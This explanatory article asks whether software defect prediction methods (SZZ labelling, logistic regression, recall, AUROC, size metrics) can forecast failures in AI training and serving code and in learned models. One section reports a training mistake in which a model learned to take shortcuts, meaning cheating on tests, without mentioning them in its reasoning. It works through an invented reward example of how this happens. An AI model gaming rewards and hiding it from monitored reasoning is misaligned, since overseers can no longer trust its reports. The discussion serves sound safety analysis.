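# Can software defect prediction methods forecast failures in learned AI systems?

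## How defect prediction works, and what counts as a failure in a learned system

Software defect prediction uses measurements made in advance to estimate which parts of a program contain mistakes. Engineers have worked on it since the early 1970s, mostly for economic reasons. A large program has thousands of files, and carefully reviewing each one takes a skilled person hours. *Retrospective* (Menzies, 2025), a look back at an influential 2007 paper on the subject, gives the usual justification: budgets for checking software are finite and bugs cluster in some parts of the code, so even an imperfect prediction is useful if it shows where the expensive checking should go.

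Neural networks, the learned systems behind chatbots, image recognisers and coding agents, also fail, and nobody can check everything they might do. Their developers also have measurements of each network's size, training, data and earlier versions. Whether these measurements can forecast failures as measurements of code do depends on what a defect predictor computes, and on what counts as a failure, or the cause of one, in a system whose behaviour no programmer wrote down.

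### Building a defect predictor

An engineer first chooses the unit of prediction, the thing that will get a risk score. *Understanding Software Defect Prediction* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual choices as files, classes (bundles of data and the functions that work on them) and single functions. File scores help a team plan its testing before a release. Another approach, called just-in-time prediction, scores each commit (a change that a developer submits) by estimating whether it introduces a bug, so the developer gets the score while they still remember the edit.

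The next step is to collect measurements. Product metrics describe the code itself, such as its length, and process metrics describe how people made it, such as the number of developers who edited it. *(Step 1) Data Collection*, a chapter of an online tutorial, requires the measurements to come from activity before the release and the labels to come from bugs that surface after it. Otherwise, the predictor would learn from information that isn't available at the time of the forecast.

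Labelling the data takes the most work. A predictor learns from past units labelled defective or clean, but projects do not record these labels, so researchers reconstruct them from two archives. The issue tracker holds bug reports and feature requests, and the version control system holds every commit, with its author, date, message and the lines it changed. The standard procedure for joining the two is SZZ, named after the initials of its three inventors. *Issues with SZZ* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2019) describes how it works.

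SZZ first identifies the commits that fixed bugs. It searches commit messages for numbers that match reports in the bug tracker, then checks each match against four conditions: the report has been marked as fixed at least once, the commit's author is the person responsible for the report, the message repeats the report's title or description, and the report has one of the changed files attached. SZZ accepts the match if at least two conditions hold. If only one holds, the message must also contain a word such as "bug" or "fix", or make clear that the number refers to a report.

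For every line that a fix changed or removed, SZZ then uses the version history to find the earlier commit that last touched that line. That commit is a candidate for having introduced the bug. SZZ accepts the candidate if it predates the bug report. If it came after the report, the bug was already in the program, so SZZ keeps the candidate only if it was part of a bug fix (perhaps a partial one) or also introduced another bug.

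For just-in-time prediction the labelling can stop there, because the unit of prediction is the commit. For file-level prediction, someone still has to decide which releases contained the bug. *An extensive empirical study of inconsistent labels in multi-version-project defect data sets* (2021) describes one method, which labels a file defective in any release between the commit that introduced the bug and the commit that fixed it. Many data sets use a cruder rule that assigns to a release the bugs reported in its first six months. Files with no assigned bugs are labelled "clean". Each of these steps can introduce errors, and the two rules can give the same file different labels.

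The tutorial gives an example with four files. Commits fixed files A, B and C within six months of release 1.0, so a six-month window labels those three defective and D clean. But the bug in B affected release 0.9, and the bug in D, though present in 1.0, took more than six months to fix. Using the affected release recorded in each report, the defective files are A, C and D.

Once each past unit has its measurements and its label, the rest is ordinary statistics. A common choice of model is logistic regression, which turns the measurements of a file into a probability that it is defective:

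p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The x's are the measurements, and the fitting procedure picks the b's that make the recorded labels most probable. Suppose the fit gives −4 for b₀, 0.002 for each line of code and 0.1 for each past change. For a file of 500 lines with 12 changes, the brackets in the exponent contain −4 + 1 + 1.2 = −1.8, which gives a probability of about 0.14. For a file of 1,200 lines with 20 changes, they contain 0.4, which gives about 0.60. Decision trees, forests of trees and small neural networks can make the same predictions, but their arithmetic is harder to read.

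Any of these models can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so engineers test them on data that was not used to fit them. In *An Experience Report on Defect Modelling in Practice*, Tantithamthavorn and Hassan (2018) use the out-of-sample bootstrap. This method fits the model to rows drawn at random from the data, allowing duplicates, then tests it on the rows not drawn, and repeats the process many times. If the results are good enough, the team measures the files in the coming release, computes the probability that each one has a defect, and inspects them from most to least likely until time runs out.

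### An example with 200 files

In an invented example, a program has 200 files, of which 20 are faulty. The team has time to inspect 40 files, so it picks the 40 with the highest scores. Of those, 12 turn out to be faulty.

| | Faulty | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Not inspected | 8 | 152 | 160 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Recall is the share of the faulty files that the team found, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of the inspected files that were faulty, here 12 of 40, or 30%. Precision should be compared with the base rate, which is how often the problem occurs overall, here 20 in 200, or 10%. A team that picked 40 files at random would find four faulty ones on average, for a precision of 10% and a recall of 20%. With the predictor, the team finds three times as many faulty files for the same inspection time, but eight faulty files remain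 in the release.

The base rate also makes accuracy a poor measure, because a predictor that labeled every file clean would be right 90% of the time without finding any defects.

Recall and precision depend on how many files the team inspects. A team with time to inspect 80 files would probably get a higher recall and a lower precision from the same list. Researchers who want to score the ordering use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen faulty file above a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every faulty file ranks above every clean one.

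In the example there are 20 × 180 = 3,600 ways to pair a faulty file with a clean one, and the table shows the order of some of these pairs. The 12 faulty files in the top 40 rank above all 152 clean files in the remaining 160, so 1,824 pairs are in the right order. The 8 faulty files that the team missed rank below the 28 clean files it inspected, so 224 pairs are in the wrong order. The other 1,552 pairs depend on the order within the top 40 and within the remaining 160. If that order is no better than chance, half of those pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is (1,824 + 776) / 3,600, or 0.72. It could be as low as 0.51 or as high as 0.94 with the same 12 files found.

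AUROC can hide a high proportion of false alarms when faults are rare. If the program had 2,000 files, with the same 20 faulty ones among them, and the predictor still flagged 60% of the faulty files and 28 in 180 of the clean ones, the AUROC would stay at 0.72. But reviewers would get about 308 false alarms along with the 12 faulty files flagged, and precision would drop below 4%.

None of these scores depends on whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. Peng and colleagues distinguish this accuracy from ranking, which requires only the correct order. Someone who reads 0.60 as a likelihood needs about 60 in every 100 files given that value to be faulty. A model that meets this requirement is well calibrated, but a model can rank files well without being well calibrated.

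### Faults and failures

A faulty file is different from a misbehaving program. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the standard definitions of failure and fault. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, and a fault is its cause.

Suppose a shop's website has a function that divides a customer's total spending by their number of orders, and the programmer forgot that the number could be zero. The fault exists from the day the programmer saves the file, but for months nothing happens because every customer who opens the page has ordered something. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant. Then a customer with no orders opens the page, the function tries to divide by zero, and the page crashes. The crash is the failure, and the input that triggered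 the fault is its activation pattern.

Avižienis and colleagues place the "error" between a fault and a failure, as a wrong state inside the system that may or may not reach the user. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows an international standard in which an error can also be the human mistake that introduced the fault. In both accounts, a failure can follow when the system runs into a fault. A failure mode is a named kind of failure, which might be a crash or a late response for a website, or flattering the user or making a tool call (a request to another program) that does not work for a chatbot.

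Khlaaf also distinguishes software failures from hardware failures. A bearing or a circuit can fail at random, through wear or radiation, and engineers can measure how often that happens. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause that remains until somebody changes the design. The triggering conditions may be so intricate that nobody manages to reproduce them, as Avižienis and colleagues say of most faults that survive testing in large programs, but the cause still exists, so it makes sense to look for it in the text of the program.

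Defect prediction estimates where the faults are, but most of its labels begin with bug reports, which describe failures. A fault that no user has triggered yet produces no report, so its file is labeled clean.

### How a neural network comes about

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers, called weights or parameters, that are learned rather than entered by hand. Together with the layout of the layers, they determine what the network does with an input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that such models learn a task from data, whereas ordinary software relies on instructions written by people.

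People do write the training code. It describes the layers, loads the data and then repeats one short procedure. It takes a batch of examples, computes the network's outputs, and expresses as a single number, the loss L, how far those outputs are from the wanted ones. It then works out how a small change in each parameter θ would alter the loss, and moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers it:

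new θ = old θ − η × ∂L/∂θ

The developers choose the learning rate η, which sets the size of each step. A training run is one execution of the whole procedure. For the largest models, pre-training, the first and longest stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and uses billions or trillions of examples.

Most developers start with a pre-trained model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as radiological images or questions with good answers. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the training procedure rewards some outputs and penalises others. Then they build the model into a product with filters, tools and a user interface, and after release they often update it by fine-tuning it again. A model in daily use may therefore be the result of many successive training runs, each starting from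 the parameters produced by the previous one.

Problems can start at several points in this chain. Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model to separate complaints from other customer messages, using 5,000 messages that its staff have sorted by hand. The problem may be in the code that prepares the text. If one line cuts off every message after 50 words, the model never receives complaints that come later in a long message. This is an ordinary software fault that can be traced to a specific line in a file.

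The problem may also lie in the training data or the training run. The staff may have taken all 5,000 messages from one month, when hardly anyone complained about deliveries, or someone may have set the learning rate too high. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) describes such cases, in which a network can misbehave even though the code that builds it has no bugs. The network's decision logic comes partly from its training and the structure of the model, so reading the source code will not reveal all of it.

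The model may also file sarcastic praise ("Wonderful, a third broken kettle") under "other" even though the code is right, the data look reasonable and the run went normally. The problem is then in the learned behaviour itself. This is a failure by the definition of Avižienis and colleagues, because the company wanted that message among the complaints. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) also counts output with the wrong meaning as a failure, even when the service is running smoothly.

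It is less clear that there is a fault. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) cautions that a wrong classification need not point to a bug in the program, because a statistical model cannot be right every time. The definition that Humbatova and colleagues use, as *TopoMap* (2025) reports it, requires a human mistake during development or training. The 2024 survey requires only a root cause, which can be a flaw in the algorithm, model design or data quality. One could say that the staff should have included more sarcasm in the dataset, but they would learn this only from the failure, and one could say the same of any kind of message the dataset lacked.

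The choice of unit is therefore wider. For the training code, the unit can still be a file or a commit. For the data and the training run, it might be a dataset or the whole run. For the learned behaviour, it might be a model or a single input to it.

### What defect prediction takes for granted

The procedure for ordinary code rests on four assumptions. One is that faults sit in identifiable units, because the table of labels makes sense only if each fault belongs to a file or commit. SZZ applies this assumption by treating the lines that a repair changed as the bug's location.

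Defect prediction also assumes a specification, a statement of what the program should do that people can use to tell when it has done something wrong. Avižienis and colleagues also count failures that result from a specification that describes the intended function badly. In many projects the issue tracker stands in for a written specification, so a bug is whatever somebody reported as one and a developer agreed to repair.

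The third assumption of the fitted model is that future units will resemble past ones. The b's in the formula describe how size and change were related to faults in earlier releases, and the forecast applies them unchanged to the next release. The forecast also depends on other conditions staying the same. According to Peng and colleagues, the spread of the measurements, the share of defective units and labelling practices can all differ when a predictor moves from one project to another.

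Finally, fixing one fault should not affect the rest of the program. The team in the example fixes 12 files and concludes that 8 faulty ones remain, which is correct only if the 12 fixes did not break any of the 180 clean files. Programmers sometimes break one thing while fixing another, and defect prediction treats the bad fix as a new fault with its own commit, which SZZ can trace.

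## Defects in the code and pipelines that produce AI models

People write the code that trains a model, evaluates it and runs it on users' requests, so a team can build a defect predictor for that code as it would for a web shop. The accuracy of the forecasts depends on whether anyone notices the bugs in this code and how closely those bugs resemble the ones that predictors usually learn from.

### How bugs in machine-learning projects compare with other bugs

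Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems*, compared bugs that affect learned components with other bugs in the same systems. They chose 40 open-source systems from GitHub, including a face-swapping tool and a speech recogniser. From these they sampled 386 closed reports and accepted code changes whose titles or tags contained a word such as "bug" or "error", and read each one. They counted a bug as a machine-learning bug if it affected a learned component, even if the faulty code was elsewhere. The sample contained 109 machine-learning bugs, 119 other bugs and 158 items that were not bugs.

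Many of those 158 items were users' questions or mistakes, messages from automated accounts, or reports that nobody could reproduce. Labelling files from keywords alone would therefore produce many false labels. SZZ would avoid some of them because it starts from bug-fixing commits.

Machine-learning bugs were 47.8% of the real bugs that Morovati and colleagues counted in 40 projects. They conclude that learned components are more error-prone than the rest of the system, since those components take only about 10% of development time. But the 10% comes from an earlier publication, not from these projects. The share of machine-learning bugs also varied a lot with the framework, the library of ready-made code for building and training networks. It was 72% in projects using PyTorch, 31% in those using TensorFlow and 15% in those using Keras. This may be partly because one of the PyTorch projects,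 Lightning, is itself a library for training networks, so almost any bug in it would affect a learned component.

The fixes also differed slightly. Morovati and colleagues measured the differences with Cliff's delta. For the number of commits in a fix, this is the chance that a random machine-learning fix took more commits than a random other fix, minus the chance that it took fewer. Cliff's delta was 0.337 for commits, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67, and 0.164 for changed lines, or an AUROC of about 0.58. More people also worked on the machine-learning fixes, and developers merged 13.7% of them without review, compared with 37.8% of the others.

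According to the paper's abstract, machine-learning bugs are more costly to fix, but neither the time from opening a report to closing it (p = 0.423) nor the experience of the developers who fixed the bugs differed significantly. Calendar time is a poor measure of effort, so these results don't settle whether the bugs are more costly. The size of a fix is known only after someone has found the bug, which is too late for a forecast. The difference in review matters more for prediction. If a predictor fitted to ordinary code uses the number of reviewers, the same number may indicate a different risk in the code around a model.

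In *An Empirical Study on Bugs Inside PyTorch*, Ho, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023) classified 194 fixed bugs in the deep learning framework and concluded that they were more like bugs in traditional software than bugs specific to deep learning. Wrong program logic caused 25.8% of them, inconsistent changes to the interfaces between parts of the library caused 25.3%, and wrongly implemented algorithms caused 12.4%. Mismatched array dimensions, which one might expect to be a typical neural-network bug, caused only 0.5%.

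Ho and colleagues also found that 40.6% of the bugs were in PyTorch's core, the code for basic mathematical operations on which the rest depends. Clustering like this makes defect prediction worthwhile, but the core also contains a lot of functionality, and the percentage is not a rate per line. They compare their results with an earlier study of TensorFlow, in which most bugs were in newly contributed features that developers had not fully integrated. A predictor trained on where bugs occur in one framework could therefore flag the wrong code in the other.

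Ho and colleagues sorted PyTorch's bug reports by how many users had reacted to them and worked down from the top, so their sample also favours bugs that people noticed. About 35% of the bugs they studied caused crashes, and 32% made a function behave wrongly.

### Silent bugs

*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) defines a silent bug as one that makes a model compute or behave wrongly without a crash, a hang or an error message. The model may still train and appear to work. A crash is noticeable and often points to a line of code, but a user who sees a suspicious result from a silent bug will find it hard to trace to a particular fault in the framework.

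A common mistake in PyTorch training code is forgetting to reset the gradients. In each training step, PyTorch computes the gradient of the loss, ∂L/∂θ, and adds it to a stored total, which the programmer has to reset with zero_grad before the next step. Suppose the gradients for one parameter in three successive steps are 4, −1 and −2. With the resets, the third step uses −2 and raises the parameter. Without them, it uses 4 − 1 − 2 = 1 and lowers the parameter, which is the wrong direction. The program still runs, and the loss may still fall, though more slowly or to a worse value, so the developers may blame the data or the learning rate.

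Two small collections of bugs suggest that most silent bugs belong to a file and a commit that a defect predictor could score. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for checking PyTorch models before training, examines both collections. One has 28 reported PyTorch bugs with reproduced code, of which 13 raise an error, 6 are really questions, and 9 are silent. The other has 18 silent training errors. Of these 27 silent bugs, 21 were outside the model's own definition, in the training loop, the data pipeline, the framework or the code that spreads training over many chips. For example, one program shuffled the inputs and their labels independently, so they no longer matched.

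Silent bugs are hard to find in large enough numbers to learn from. Testers need an oracle, a rule that decides whether an output is right. The rule is trivial for a crash, but for a silent bug a tester might have to run the same operation on two kinds of chip and compare the results, which catches only numerical differences between the chips. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) concludes that no universal oracle can reliably catch every silent bug. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) reports that bugs in libraries for large language models escape testing mainly because of inadequate oracles, inadequate test cases and the code that runs those test cases.

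Researchers have therefore collected silent bugs a few dozen at a time. *TTrace* (2025) describes 11 from the public reports of Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, two libraries for training large models. In some, operations received outdated or wrongly scaled inputs. Its tool detected all 11 in the old code. It also found 3 new bugs in the latest releases, which NVIDIA confirmed. *Ekka* (2026) gathers 90 silent errors from vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source systems for serving models, with 70 from closed reports and 20 from reports that were still open. Its automated method for finding the cause costs about $30 a case, but someone first has to suspect that the output is wrong.

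These collections are small for fitting a model with dozens of measurements. Undiscovered silent bugs are a bigger problem, because the table lists their files as clean. In the example with 200 files, some of the 28 "clean" files that the team inspected might contain silent bugs. The predictor would have been correct to flag those files, but its score would count them as false alarms. If silent bugs tend to occur in different code from bugs that crash, the predictor will learn to find the bugs that crash.

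### Failures when people run open models

Many failures involve no faulty file in the model's repository. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, studied what goes wrong when people run or fine-tune openly available language models on their own machines. They confirmed 705 failures from 5,302 reports on the official GitHub pages of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen model families. Two people independently labelled each failure. The table groups the counts.

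| Cause | Crash | Wrong output or behaviour | Hang or slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment and infrastructure | 227 | 69 | 24 | 320 |
| User's configuration or usage | 104 | 70 | 7 | 181 |
| Defect in the software | 35 | 63 | 3 | 101 |
| Data and input | 46 | 37 | 0 | 83 |
| Unknown | 19 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 431 | 239 | 35 | 705 |

Most environment problems come from incompatible versions. A model may need one version of a library while the program that serves it needs another, though each works by itself. A file-level predictor cannot represent this fault because it lies in the combination of versions. A predictor could assess combinations instead of files, but lines of code and number of authors would not describe them well.

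Software defects, the conventional target of defect prediction, caused 101 of the 705 failures, or 14%. By the counts in the table, they caused 8% of the crashes but 26% of the failures with wrong output or behaviour. About half of these defects were in the tokenizer, the component that converts text into the numbered pieces a model works with, or in related text processing. Many involved special tokens, such as those that mark the beginning or end of a text. If the software handles these tokens wrongly, the model may process the conversation incorrectly or produce malformed text, and a user could easily mistake this for a fault in the model.

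These proportions describe failures reported in public by people who run models themselves. Yu and colleagues excluded failures during pre-training and found candidate reports by searching for words such as "error", "crash" and "unexpected". The reports would not include a slight loss of quality that nobody noticed.

### Predicting which Python bugs escape testing

Most machine-learning code is written in Python, where many mistakes appear only when the program runs. In *Will It Break in Production?*, De Rosa and Liguori (2026) tried to predict residual defects in Python projects, the defects that survive testing and surface after release. Unlike ordinary defect predictors, their method starts from known faults and estimates whether each one escaped testing.

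De Rosa and Liguori assembled 4,525 faults, about half of them residual, meaning that developers had not caught them before release. They described each fault with 83 measurements, covering size, complexity, comments, links between parts of the code, and the history of changes and developers. A less usual measurement was how improbable a function's text was under a statistical model trained on 150,000 Python files. The residual faults in the training data came from an existing collection. To find faults that developers had caught before release, they searched commit messages for words such as "fix" and applied rules based on dates, version numbers and who reported the problem. They checked 400 of these labels by hand, and about 95% were right.

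The best model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It was tested on 505 faults from 16 projects, and 284 of the faults were residual.

| | Residual | Caught before release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 255 | 155 | 410 |
| Not flagged | 29 | 66 | 95 |
| Total | 284 | 221 | 505 |

The random forest had a recall of 90% and a precision of 62%, compared with a base rate of 56%. It flagged 410 of the 505 faults, of which 255 were residual, while 410 picked at random would have included about 231 residual faults. De Rosa and Liguori also report an F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), of 0.735. Calling every fault residual would give a precision of 0.56, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.72. The measurements do carry some information, but De Rosa and Liguori's claim that the model substantially reduces inspection work is hard to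 reconcile with the fact that it flagged 81% of the faults.

Language models did worse when given only the code. Gemini 3 Pro reached an F1 of 0.723 by labelling almost every fault residual, including 211 of the 221 that developers had caught before release. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 missed most of the residual faults. All three models are now old, so these results are little evidence of how well current models would do.

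The age of the code was among the most useful measurements, and older code was more likely to hold residual faults. The labelling may explain part of this, because any problem reported before a project's first stable release counts as caught before release, and code is young at that point. Ten of the 16 test projects also appear in the training data, though with different commits, so the test does not measure how well the model would do on projects absent from the training data.

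The study covers Python projects in general and pools their results. Searches of the preprint server arXiv for defect prediction in machine-learning repositories, and for prediction of defects in single changes to TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras, found no predictor built specifically for such code. One may exist elsewhere. The standard data come from other kinds of software. *ApacheJIT* (Keshavarz and Nagappan, 2022) provides 106,674 commits from 14 Apache projects, 28,239 of which introduced bugs. *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (2025) examines three well-known predictors, all first evaluated on Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and OpenStack, a system for running cloud services.

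Building a comparable data set for machine learning would take a lot of work. Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2022), in *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems*, could reproduce only about 5.3% of the GitHub bugs they reviewed. Their final benchmark has 100 bugs, 62 of them from GitHub, and the projects' own tests could confirm the fix for only 13.3% of those 62. A predictor may still be possible, because SZZ can label a commit without reproducing the bug, but checking those labels would be slow.

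### A misapplied penalty in a training run

A fault in training code can also change what a model learns, so the failure appears in the model rather than in the code. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes such a case at Google. During a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

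An invented example shows how the mistake could produce this result. Suppose a model gets 1 point when its program passes a set of tests, and a grader subtracts 0.8 points if it detects that the program cheats, for example by storing the expected answers. The grader is supposed to read only the program, from which it detects half of the cheating. A cheating program that passes the tests therefore scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 points on average, whatever the model wrote in its reasoning. Now suppose one wrong argument in a function call also gives the grader the reasoning, and the grader detects all cheating mentioned there. Cheating that the reasoning mentions now scores 0.2 points, while cheating that it doesn't mention still averages 0.6. Reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring outputs more likely, so it pushes the model towards leaving the cheating out of its reasoning.

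The fault fits the definitions of ordinary software well because it involves a human mistake, a wrong instruction or setting, and a change that would correct it. If the correction is a commit, SZZ can trace the lines it replaced. But correcting the code does not correct a model already trained with the wrong penalty, so the developers also have to return to an earlier copy of the parameters or train the model further.

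Google's training code is private, so outsiders cannot compute its metrics, but the usual ones would probably have given little warning. A wrong argument adds almost nothing to a file's length or complexity. One of the predictors tested on Qt and OpenStack relies on the number of lines a commit adds, and would rate a one-line edit as very safe. A file-level predictor might have flagged the reward code if it was long, old or frequently changed. That would have given a reviewer reason to check the file, but not to look for a penalty that teaches concealment. If the mistake was in a configuration file, De Rosa and Liguori's data would not help either, because they excluded configuration errors from their collection of residual faults.

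A test of the model's behaviour was more likely to catch the problem. The model seemed to have improved when judged by the number of shortcuts it openly discussed, so the test had to find shortcuts in its actions and then check whether its reasoning mentioned them. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Three serving bugs at Anthropic

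Serving code can make a model's answers worse without any change to its parameters. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's language model Claude complained that its answers had become worse or inconsistent. According to the company's postmortem, summarised in Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*, the problem first looked like normal variation but came from three separate bugs, none of them caused by heavy demand.

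One bug sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second was a misconfiguration that added odd characters or broken code to outputs. The third was in the compiled code that selects a model's next piece of text. A language model gives each possible next piece a probability, and the serving software often considers only the k most probable ones. Anthropic's system used an approximate method to find them faster. XLA, a compiler that translates programs into instructions for specialised chips, translated this method incorrectly, so the system chose lower-quality outputs more often than it should have.

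Anthropic admitted that it took too long to notice the problems internally, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. The repairs came in stages. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* dates the removal of the misconfiguration to 2 September and the first routing repair to 4 September. Anthropic used a rollback to address the compiler problem on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and on 12 September for Opus 3. Also on 12 September, the incident report on Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 to the affected models.

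Defect prediction would have been most likely to help with the routing bug. Routing logic is ordinary code, so a team can measure its size, complexity and history. If developers had changed it often, a predictor could have ranked it among the riskiest code, though finding the mistake would still have taken a careful reviewer or a good test. For the misconfiguration, measures of program structure mean little, since a settings file may have no branches or functions to count. The team could still track how often the file changed and who changed it.

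The compiler bug is the hardest for a predictor to catch. A predictor would have had to score the compiler's files as well as Anthropic's own, because the code that called the approximate method could be short and correct. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) notes that research on silent bugs has mostly looked at users' programs and libraries, and calls compilers a critical but understudied part of AI software.

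## Size: lines of code and numbers of parameters

Length is the easiest property of a program to measure. A tool can count the lines in thousands of files within seconds, whatever the program does. Length is also one of the oldest predictors of defects. In 1971 Akiyama, an engineer at Fujitsu, fitted a straight line relating the number of defects in each module (self-contained part) of a system to the module's length. In *Software metrics*, Fenton and Neil (1999) write that they believe this was the first attempt to predict software quality from measurements. The obvious counterpart for a neural network is its number of parameters, which its developers also know before anyone uses it.

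### Defect count and defect density

With L for the lines of code in a module and D for its defects, Akiyama's formula is

D = 4.86 + 0.018 L

For a module of 1,000 lines it gives 4.86 + 18 = 22.86, or about 23 defects. Each further 100 lines adds 1.8.

The formula is based on data from only nine modules. *A Software Physics Analysis of Akiyama's Debugging Data* (Funami and Halstead, 1975) tested another measure on the same nine, an estimate of the programmer's mental effort based on counts of symbols in the code. Its correlation with the number of bugs was 0.982. But the longest module was nearly eight times as long as the shortest, so almost any measure that grows with length would have correlated well.

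Defect count is the number of defects in a module, and defect density is that number divided by the module's length, usually in thousands of lines. The two can move in opposite directions, as they do in Akiyama's formula.

| Lines in the module | Predicted defects | Defects per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| 10,000 | 184.9 | 18.5 |

Akiyama's modules ran from about 700 to 5,500 instructions, so the first and last rows extrapolate beyond the data, though they show how the arithmetic works. The constant 4.86 is a large share of the predicted defects in a short module and a very small share in a long one, so the formula predicts more defects in longer modules but fewer per line.

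If every module takes the same time to review, a team should start with the modules that have the highest defect counts. If review time depends on length, defect density matters more. By the formula, reviewers who can read 10,000 lines would cover 185 defects in one module of that length, but 229 in ten modules of 1,000 lines each.

### Tests on telephone software

Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), in *Quantitative Analysis of Faults and Failures in a Complex Software System*, tested size as a predictor on two releases of an Ericsson telephone switching system. The study covered 140 modules with 1,669 faults in one release and 246 modules with 3,646 faults in the next. A small number of modules contained most of the faults but not most of the code, and Fenton and Ohlsson found little or no support for size as a predictor. A replication on consumer products found some support, though not in every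 project. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, later repeated the study on five releases of another Ericsson product and compared the results.

Galinac Grbac and colleagues also concluded that size measures are not useful for predicting which modules are prone to faults. Two of the releases they studied had 71 modules each, but the first had 1,523 faults and the second had 4,037. Module length explains part of the difference, since 24 modules in the first release exceeded 10,000 lines, compared with 43 in the second. The second release had roughly 1.6 times as much code, estimated from the midpoints of the reported size ranges, but 2.7 times as many faults.

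They did find fault densities of the same order of magnitude across releases and products. A manager could therefore use size to estimate roughly how many faults to expect in a whole system and budget for repairs, but not to decide which modules to inspect.

### Metrics that stand in for size

Size can also make other measurements look more useful than they are. In *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (1999; journal version 2001), El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel examined a large telecommunications framework written in C++. They used standard class metrics, such as the number of links to other classes, and counted a class as faulty if one of its faults had caused a failure in use. Tested one at a time, the metrics they expected from earlier studies were associated with faults, but none of these associations remained once they controlled for class size.

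An invented example with 200 classes shows how this can happen. Half the classes are small, each with a 5% chance of a fault, and half are large, each with a 25% chance. Large classes tend to have more links to other classes, but these links have no effect on the chance of a fault.

| | Many links | Few links |
|---|---|---|
| Small classes | 1 faulty of 20 | 4 faulty of 80 |
| Large classes | 20 faulty of 80 | 5 faulty of 20 |
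| All classes | 21 faulty of 100 | 9 faulty of 100 |

In the bottom row, classes with many links appear more than twice as risky as classes with few. The difference disappears within either size group. The number of links would still rank the classes better than chance, but a line count would rank them better and with less effort.

Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected that a confounder must causally precede the variable it confounds. Code length comes after the design, which engineers can often measure before anyone has written the code. If extra links between classes force programmers to write extra code, controlling for size removes part of a real effect. This matters to someone writing design guidelines, who needs to know what causes faults, but a forecaster who already has the code only needs to know whether a metric improves a forecast that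 includes code length.

Whether size confounds the relationship between a metric and defects seems to depend on the metric. Tahir and Xiao (2021) note that El Emam and colleagues, as well as a 2014 study, found a significant confounding effect for most object-oriented metrics. In their own analysis of seven metrics, coupling (the number of links between classes) was the only one for which size consistently accounted for part of the relationship with defects. They recommend checking for the effect in the data being used.

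### Fenton and Neil's critique

*A Critique of Software Defect Prediction Models* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) raised broader objections. One was that nobody knew how defects related to failures. A module might have 20 defects that users rarely trigger, while another has one that crashes the system every day. The paper also objected to treating size or complexity as the whole explanation for defects. A module with few recorded defects may be well written or little tested, and its length doesn't show which. The paper also found statistical mistakes, and little support for the popular idea that defect density is lowest at some ideal module size.

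Fenton and Neil proposed Bayesian networks, which use probabilities to link causes and effects and can include staff skill and testing effort as well as size. They complained that industry still relied on counts of lines and defects, measures that had been around for nearly 30 years.

Later researchers answered the statistical objections best, as they now routinely test predictors on data not used for fitting and combine measurements. Galinac Grbac and colleagues summarise work on NASA's data in which combinations did better than any single measurement, although the best measurements varied between data sets.

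In *Source Code Metrics for Software Defects Prediction*, Rebro, Rossi and Chren (2023) checked 275 releases of 39 Java projects for largely redundant metrics and dropped two before ranking the rest. A class's depth in the inheritance tree and its number of public attributes were among the best, though the number of public attributes is also a measure of size. They kept lines of code out of the ranking as a separate baseline, so the ranking doesn't show how much each metric would add for a team that already knows the length of every class.

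The objection about failures still applies, because even a perfect forecast of the number of faults in a file would not show how often users will encounter those faults.

### Why more parameters usually mean fewer errors

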